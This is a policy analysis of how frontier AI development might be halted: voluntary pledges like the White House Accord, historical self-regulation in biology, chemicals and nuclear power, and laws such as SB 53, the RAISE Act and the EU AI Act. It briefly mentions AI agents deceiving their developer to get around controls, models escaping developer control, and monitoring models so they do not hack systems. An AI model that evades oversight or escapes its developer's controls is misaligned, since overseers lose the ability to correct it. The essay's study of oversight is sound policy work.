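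These replies committed the executives to very little. As Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed Amodei's plan. Of the three men who answered him, only Altman is reported to have taken on a specific duty. Musk's version would also let a developer use its most capable model internally, where it could speed up the research Amodei wanted to slow.

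Governments were less receptive. According to Alberto's newsletter commentary, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. A law to slow development had little chance in Washington that month, so the practical choice was between another voluntary pledge and no new agreement.

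### What the White House Accord asks for

On September 29, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives agreed to four layers of control, which the table summarises from the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

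| Layer | What each company promises | What it can still decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Which findings call for a response |
| Internal team | To have staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | How much power the team has |
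| Outside auditor | To have an independent body assess the controls | Which auditor to hire |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems | What counts as fixing a problem |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. For now, they have no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

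None of the accord's four layers includes a capability threshold or a stop clause. A company must fix any problem its auditors find, but it could keep training the model while it does so. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and G42's framework both contain firmer promises to halt. The accord's main addition is the auditor, which the Seoul agreement did not require. Even so, some of the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

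Trump called the accord "morally binding". Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* explains that a company that breaks the accord commits no new offence and owes no fine, and that the government gains no power to block its model. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", but he didn't say how it would work.

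In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the libertarian Cato Institute argues that the accord could have more force than this, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to punish a developer that broke its public promises. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers. For a first deception it usually obtains an order, and it can seek fines if the company violates that order. The institute also argues that audits would help courts tell a reckless developer from one that had an accident despite taking care.

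This kind of enforcement would be hardest on the companies that made the clearest promises. Suppose one developer promises to stop training if its model scores above 50 on a named test, and another promises to maintain "robust internal controls". Both find a dangerous ability and keep training. The FTC can show that the first developer broke its promise, but the second can argue that its controls were robust. A lawyer for either company would have good reason to recommend the vaguer wording.

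Some companies at the White House that day did not sign the accord, even though signing was politically easy. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. They may have had reasons unrelated to safety.

A newer pledge is closer to a promise to stop. In November, ten AI companies and six governments, including Canada's and France's, backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.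 A company can easily add a new pledge before it has carried out an old one, as Mistral AI did when it signed, since METR lists it among the companies that have published no framework since making the Seoul promise.

### The argument against starting with pledges

Critics object that a company writing its own promise also chooses its own limits. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, made this case in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), five days after Amodei's essay. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Karpf adds that Amodei has consistently called for regulation, but only of a kind that would give Anthropic an advantage, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock-market listing.

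Karpf objects in most detail to embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose severe fines. He also doubts that evaluators would stay independent. He argues that they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earn a fifth as much as the employees at the next desk, and will have a stake in its success if Anthropic's funders pay them the same as those employees. Karpf expects the result to resemble the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved misleading accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

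METR's unpaid and openly critical reviews of Anthropic give some grounds for hope, though METR's staff could still be tempted by jobs at the company. The Enron comparison also shows that a legal duty to hire an auditor is not enough, since American law already required Enron to have its accounts audited. After the scandal, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors, and the White House Accord has no equivalent.

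Amodei asked governments to make other companies admit evaluators, and in November he outlined principles for legislation, so Karpf is less convincing when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei's proposals may still favour Anthropic, because a company that helps write a rule can choose one it already meets. But a company can also support a useful rule for selfish reasons, so lawmakers have to judge each rule by its effects.

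A pledge can also make a law look unnecessary. Trump said at the signing that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". By October 7, senators had left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

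This timing doesn't prove that the accord displaced a law. Congress had struggled to agree on AI regulation before anyone signed it, and Trump had already rejected a slowdown. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The accord probably gave officials a ready answer to calls for regulation more than it stopped a bill that would otherwise have passed. The people who spent years writing and testing safety frameworks could also have spent some of that time persuading lawmakers, though nobody can say how much they would have achieved.

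Collective pledges also give companies a reason to promise little. Google, OpenAI and xAI all signed the same pledge and could all claim the same credit for it, though their frameworks differ greatly in what they would require the company to halt. If customers and officials give every signatory equal credit, a company gains nothing by promising more than the pledge requires, and it stands to lose more if one of its models reaches a threshold.

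### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

Biologists in the 1970s showed that a voluntary halt can work and lead to official rules. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different sources. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines.

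Scientists appear to have respected the moratorium. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment that matched its estimated risk. NIH issued guidelines in June 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants, so a laboratory that ignored the rules could lose its funding. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 as evidence accumulated that the work was safer than many had feared.

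The moratorium's signatories gave up some priority in research, but it lasted only about seven months and few of them had a product to sell. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg pointed out that most of the scientists had worked in public institutions and could speak without worrying about commercial interests. Discipline weakened as competition grew. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing a Harvard group to clone the insulin gene. They used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria, before NIH had certified it. They said they destroyed the resulting material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid.

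AI developers are in a harder position than the biologists were. They raise money from investors and customers, so no agency can end their research by withdrawing a grant. The biologists listed the experiments they would put off, and a colleague could usually tell whether a proposed experiment was on the list, but an AI developer often discovers what its model can do only after training it. The biologists also stopped before anyone had shown the danger was real, whereas an if-then commitment allows work to continue until a test shows a warning sign.

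Even this success did not lead to a general law. Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate recombinant DNA in 1977 but passed none. The state controlled most of the field through its funding, and private companies without federal grants followed the guidelines voluntarily.

### What happened when chemical companies policed themselves

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no such means of pressure. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation worldwide. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched the programme in 1988. The association's members had to adopt principles and codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies, but it did not punish those that fell short.

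King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme made members cleaner. They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size and industry. Members improved more slowly than companies outside the programme. Because companies chose whether to join, the comparison can't prove that joining slowed improvement, but it doesn't support the claim that the codes sped it up.

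Lenox and Nash (2003) later found that Responsible Care had attracted a disproportionate share of the industry's heavier polluters. These companies had the most to gain from a respected label, and without penalties they risked little by adopting it. Critics have the same worry about AI pledges, and with Responsible Care researchers could measure it.

The programme seems to have worked better against accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that it reduced the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by about two-thirds. A company that has an explosion loses equipment and may lose workers, while much of the harm from its routine emissions falls on other people. AI pledges may follow the same pattern. A developer has its own reasons to stop thieves from taking its model, but much weaker ones to guard against an unlikely catastrophe that would mostly harm others.

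The comparison with AI has limits. Responsible Care covered well over a hundred companies, while a handful of frontier developers can watch each other more closely. The chemical codes also concerned gradual improvement rather than a decision to stop. But King and Lenox could expose the programme's failure only because federal law required every large plant to report its emissions, whether or not it belonged to the programme. Nobody has a comparable record of AI developers' tests and training runs. The chemical association later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems, a step the White House Accord's signatories have promised from the start.

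### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

American nuclear operators built a much stronger system of self-regulation. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within the year, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. INPO's inspectors, some of them on loan from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The grades are confidential, but *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes annual meetings at which INPO's president showed the chief executives how each company had done. Poor grades could also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

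Rees's title refers to the operators' shared fate. They believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so each had a reason to care how the others behaved. This made peer pressure unusually strong, but it wasn't always enough. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, for years, but the owner acted only after the regulator made the problem too expensive to ignore. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then put pressure on the owner's board, and the company's top executives left the following year. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

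Amodei hopes AI developers will see their fates as shared. He wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. But AI developers compete for customers, while most utilities that ran nuclear reactors in the 1980s had no competitors in their regions. Those utilities could share a better safety procedure without losing customers, and a frightened customer could not switch to another supplier. An AI developer may gain customers from a rival's accident, and it risks helping its rivals if it lets their staff inspect its work. Inspectors would also have to keep up with models that change every few months, while a reactor runs for decades.

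The companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to meet regularly and could use those meetings to set up an inspectorate like INPO. But if a developer ignored its warnings for years, as Peach Bottom's owner did, the inspectorate could not ask a regulator to suspend the developer's operating licence, because American companies do not need a licence to train a model.

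## Can any existing or proposed law order a developer to stop?

Large AI developers have some legal duties even without a licensing system. California requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Illinois will add a requirement for a yearly independent audit in 2028, and the European Union can take a dangerous model off the market. None of these laws clearly gives an authority the power to halt training, though some proposals from late 2026 would.

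| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start | Can an authority order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties falling on those earning over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a framework, report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 | Not under the Act itself |
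| New York's RAISE Act | The same revenue threshold for large developers | Similar duties, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 | It relies on fines, not stop orders |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Fines, with a separate maximum for repeat violations | January 1, 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits | It relies on fines and audits, not stop orders |
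| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2, 2025, fines from August 2, 2026 | It can restrict or recall a model on the market |

### Publishing a framework and following it

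California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to describe in a framework how it handles ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. The Act doesn't set the thresholds itself, and a framework could satisfy it without committing the developer to stop under any conditions.

The Act goes beyond a pledge by requiring the company to comply with what it publishes. If the company doesn't, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion, about OpenAI's rate at the end of November, takes in that much in ten and a half minutes. The Act doesn't specify whether 60 days of forbidden training would be one violation or 60, but even 60 maximum fines would total less than half a day's revenue. The bad publicity from losing such a case might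 well hurt the company more than the fine.

The Attorney General may also be able to use California's unfair competition law, which allows courts to stop unlawful business practices. SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place, so a court might order a developer to obey its own framework. That order would be useful only while the framework still contained the developer's promise to stop.

SB 53 also gives the state information. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they take concerns to the Attorney General.

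The definition of a critical incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. The July attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Crossing a threshold isn't an incident either, so a developer doesn't have to tell the state at once when a model crosses one.

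New York's law comes closer to a licence. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law), no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But a company meets this requirement by filing the statement and paying its share of a charge, without having to pass a test. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* puts the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new state office will be able to write further rules.

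Both states considered stronger laws. Earlier Californian proposals included outside audits and a "kill switch" for certain models, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban. New York also cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

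### A binding promise that the company can rewrite

SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose a model crosses a threshold on Monday, the framework calls for a halt, and the company keeps training. On Tuesday, the company removes the halt requirement from the framework. It has broken the law for one day, and the public may not learn of the change for another month.

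The fine therefore deters a developer from openly breaking its promise, but amending the promise was already the more attractive option. The duty to justify the change makes amending a little harder. A company can't invent a reason, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. But it could truthfully write that its rivals were about to overtake it, and the Act has no test for whether that reason is good enough.

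A company can also keep its strongest promises out of the document the law enforces. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that Anthropic will make one submission for the law and another "for real" if it has to. OpenAI has a similar arrangement, since its instruction to halt development of a Critical model appears only in its Preparedness Framework.

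A reasonable argument for having two documents is that a company's lawyers would weaken its most ambitious policy if the company had to answer in court for every sentence of it. But a reader who sees a promise to stop in one document may assume that the state can enforce it.

A court may not accept the separation. SB 53 defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which also describes the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework fairly well. An Attorney General could argue that a company with two such documents must comply with both. The ban on misleading statements applies to both regardless, so a developer that announced a halt and secretly kept training would break the law whichever document contained the promise.

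### An auditor who checks compliance

Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits. SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, will require large developers to hire an independent third party each year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start on January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

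An auditor with access to the company's records could find the Monday on which it kept training in breach of its framework, but this could happen almost a year later, and the auditor could only report the breach. A compliance audit also doesn't test whether the framework is any good, so a developer with vague promises should find it easier to pass than one with precise promises.

Illinois requires companies to report critical incidents to its emergency agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because the largest developers operate in all of them. If so, those developers would have to follow the strictest state's rule unless Congress overrides it.

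### Taking a model off the European market

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the strongest powers of the four laws. The European Commission can demand documents from a developer, access a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. Under Article 93, it can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of yearly turnover. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

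Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter contains something close to a stop clause. A company that signs may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, as it would under a voluntary framework. But it must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework and any update within five business days.

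Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

Article 93 also lets the Commission make a developer's offer to reduce a systemic risk legally binding, if the developer makes the offer during talks with the Commission. The developer could then no longer cancel the promise by editing its own website. A promise to stop training at a named threshold could perhaps become binding this way, but only if the developer offered it and the Commission had already begun to look into the risk.

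The main weakness is that the Act regulates what companies place on the European market. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research and development before they reach the market. A developer that kept its most capable model in-house to automate its own research could argue that the rules didn't apply. The threat of losing European customers is a strong reason to cooperate during training if the developer intends to sell the model, but a much weaker one if the model is more useful for internal research than as a product.

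### Little enforcement to judge by

By early December 2026, New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect, and the Commission had had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months. California's November suit against OpenAI may become the first test of state power over a frontier developer. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public. SB 53 prohibits similar conduct, but so do older consumer laws.

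The Commerce Department's June order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the clearest government stop so far, and it didn't depend on any of these four laws. It concerned access by foreign nationals, which export controls normally cover. The order took effect far faster than a lawsuit would have. But if, as Anthropic said, it came without detailed written reasons, it is a poor example for a safety law to follow, because a government that can stop a model without explaining why could do so to punish a company it dislikes.

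### Two federal bills and the word "imminent"

In June 2026, Amodei wrote that transparency laws were no longer enough and that AI needed something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. He argued that frontier models should have to pass tests and audits, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that failed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

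The main safety bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23. It would require risk plans, incident reports and independent audits, with stricter rules for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The government would license the organisations that verify a developer's safety, and could revoke a licence if their work proved unreliable. The nonprofit Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

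According to Trahan's office, the bill would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach a vote in December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

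In October, Politico published a confidential draft of another bill, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model's release or use only if all of these conditions were met:

- The risk was foreseeable and imminent.
- It involved death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
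- It came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department persuaded a federal court to block the model.

No other agency or official could suspend a model, and the bill would have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Critics said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic replied that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

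The critics are right to object to the word "imminent". If tests suggest that a model halfway through training will be able to design a new pathogen, the company can still tell the court that no attack is imminent, because nobody outside the company can use the model yet. By the time an attack is imminent, someone may have stolen the model or the company may have released it. An if-then commitment is meant to take effect well before then.

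Requiring a judge's approval is easier to defend, because an order like the one in June gives a company good reason to want a court to examine the government's evidence. But a court can also do that after an order takes effect. A law could let an agency halt a model immediately and give the developer a hearing within a week. A mistaken order would then delay a harmless model by about a week, whereas under the leaked draft a dangerous model could stay in use until the court ruled.

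The burden of proof may matter more than the choice of court. Tests often fail to settle whether a model is dangerous, as Anthropic found with biology. Under the leaked draft, the government would have to prove the danger, so an ambiguous result would let the developer continue. An aircraft maker, by contrast, has to show that its aircraft is safe before it can be certified.

The draft was also lenient about evaluators, who would have to register with the Commerce Department but could certify their own competence and be paid by the developers they examined. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act's licences are meant to prevent this, though the licensing agency would need to be able to recognise a poor evaluation.

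### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published an outline for legislation that was much stronger than his company's draft. It has five parts, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in detail:

- **Risk assessments:** Developers would assess each new frontier model when they started training it or using it internally, as well as when they released it.
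- **Testing and audits:** A government agency or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators:** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit:** A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
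- **Pacing:** Authorities could block training or deployment of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei proposed no values.

Unlike the four existing laws, this proposal would clearly let an authority halt training. It also covers internal use, which the EU largely leaves out. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that authorities would have to follow clear procedures, so the power would be less arbitrary than the June order. States could generally pass stricter laws, and companies that obeyed the rules could still be sued for negligence.

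The waiting period limits how often a new model can help build the next one. A 90-day wait allows this at most about four times a year, and a 60-day wait about six times, however quickly AI learns to do the rest of the work. If a generation takes four months to build, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to about seven months at most. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. If AI could build a generation in one month, the 90-day wait would cut the pace from twelve generations a year to about three.

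So the rule would affect today's research less than the runaway process that Amodei fears most. Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, said the proposed waits were too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today", according to Common Dreams. A developer might also avoid the wait by producing a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, unless the law measured their combined progress.

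Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to judging models case by case at all. They argue that scientists can't reliably determine what dangers a model might pose, so regulators could end up approving dangerous work. This is a serious problem for any licence, but it is less damaging if the developer has to prove safety, because regulators who can't tell whether a model is safe would refuse the licence. It would be very damaging under the leaked draft, because regulators who couldn't tell would have no case.

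Other critics worry about the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who would control it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also thinks today's leading AI companies would write the rules to keep others out. The plan would exempt smaller companies, but a company that caught up with the leading ones would face all the requirements at once.

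Bullock agreed with many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for them. He pointed out that the only federal bill the company had promoted was the leaked draft, and challenged it to support a bill that contained what Amodei described. He also argued that all of Anthropic's past lobbying was consistent with wanting as little democratic oversight as possible. That is too strong, since a California State Assembly committee analysis lists Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53, which several industry groups opposed. But SB 53 gives the state no power to stop a model, so Anthropic's support for it doesn't show that the company would back a law that did. Amodei has said he will make such laws one of his top priorities, and outsiders can check in 2027 whether he has.

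### OpenAI's limits and the Casar–Sanders ban

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed that society should limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety techniques improved. According to the Greek outlet Infocom, OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Without an enforcer, the limits would be another collective pledge, although with a clearer trigger than most.

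The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress had passed comprehensive rules. Sanders compared the industry to a car racing towards a cliff, whose driver should brake rather than just slow down, according to Common Dreams.

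The temporary pause would be easier to apply than the permanent ban, because officials would only need to establish that a developer was doing advanced AI work, not that a particular model was dangerous. For the ban, the government would need a test for when a system had surpassed human abilities overall, which is difficult because models already outperform most people at some intellectual tasks and fail at others. It would also have to apply that test before a developer had finished building the system. However, a pause with no end date could stop the safety research on current models that Amodei considers so valuable.

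### A developer crosses the line and keeps going

Suppose it is March 2028, when all four existing laws should be in force. An American company subject to all four is training a model, and its tests show that the model has crossed a threshold. The company's framework calls for a halt, but the company keeps training the model and lets its engineers use it. It hasn't released the model.

| Law or proposal | How an authority might find out | What the authority could do |
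|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A summary of internal risks, or an employee | Sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Reports that the company files | Sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |
| SB 315 | The yearly audit or the company's reports | Seek a fine |
| EU AI Act | The company's notifications, or its own evaluation | Demand safeguards, bar the model from the market, fine the company |
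| Leaked Anthropic draft | An evaluator, within 72 hours if the risk is imminent | Ask a court to block release or use |
| Amodei's principles | A risk assessment or an embedded evaluator | Block the training and internal use |
| Casar–Sanders ban | Depends on how officials detect training | Enforce a pause already in force |

An employee could alert California on the first day, but the company's summary might take up to three months to arrive. The Attorney General would then have to investigate and sue, which usually takes months or years. A large training run could finish before a judge read the complaint. If the company amended its framework on the second day, the case would cover only one day of training.

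The European Commission could act sooner if the company planned to sell the model in the EU, because the company would have to keep the AI Office informed. But the Commission has no fixed deadline and would probably begin with questions and talks. It could make clear that it would not accept the model in its present state. The company might then improve its safeguards, or keep the model for internal research and give up selling it in the EU.

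Under Amodei's principles, an agency could order the training to stop. The procedure Congress wrote would determine how quickly the agency could act. A rule letting it halt work for two weeks while it gathered evidence would be much more useful than one requiring a full hearing first. The agency would still need inspectors to confirm that the company obeyed.

If a developer is in another country and sells nothing in the United States or Europe, no American state could collect a fine from it, and neither Congress nor the Commission could send inspectors into its data centre. If the developer published its model's weights, Europe could forbid companies from offering the model, but people could still download copies. Some foreign developers also fall below the $500 million revenue threshold, so even a willing Attorney General would have fewer duties to enforce against them.

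### Is it enough to control the country in the lead?

According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. While they stay ahead, an American law can control the first appearance of each new danger. It can also be much simpler than a worldwide system, because the government knows which few companies are involved and can require them to declare their data centres, so it doesn't need to search for hidden sites by satellite. It could put inspectors in the data centres and grant training licences only to companies that give them access.

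Domestic licensing can therefore support a halt of up to about the length of the lead. A 60-day wait uses a sixth of a 12-month lead, and a 90-day wait uses half of a 6-month one. Waits recur with each generation of models, so three 60-day waits in a year could use up a 6-month lead if American research stopped during each and Chinese developers kept their pace. But American researchers would keep working with older models, and Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat because they learn from American models and publications.

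Once other countries catch up with the United States in AI, American licensing still prevents accidents with American models and makes them harder to steal, but it no longer stops dangerous abilities from emerging elsewhere. For an ability such as designing pathogens, where one careless release is enough to cause serious harm, licensing in the leading country only gives the world time to prepare.

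Amodei wants to lengthen that time. He asked Congress to pass three bills restricting China's access to chips, and also wants to block exports of chip-making equipment and Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres, according to Infocom. These restrictions would make a long domestic halt safer, but they could also make China less willing to accept inspections. Chinese state media are already suspicious of American calls to slow down.

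An agreement with China would have to be ready before American developers lost their lead. If they halt with a nine-month lead, and a verified agreement takes two years to negotiate and build, work on it has to begin at least 15 months before the halt. So far, the White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Either government could use it to warn the other about an escaped model, but not to check what the other is training.
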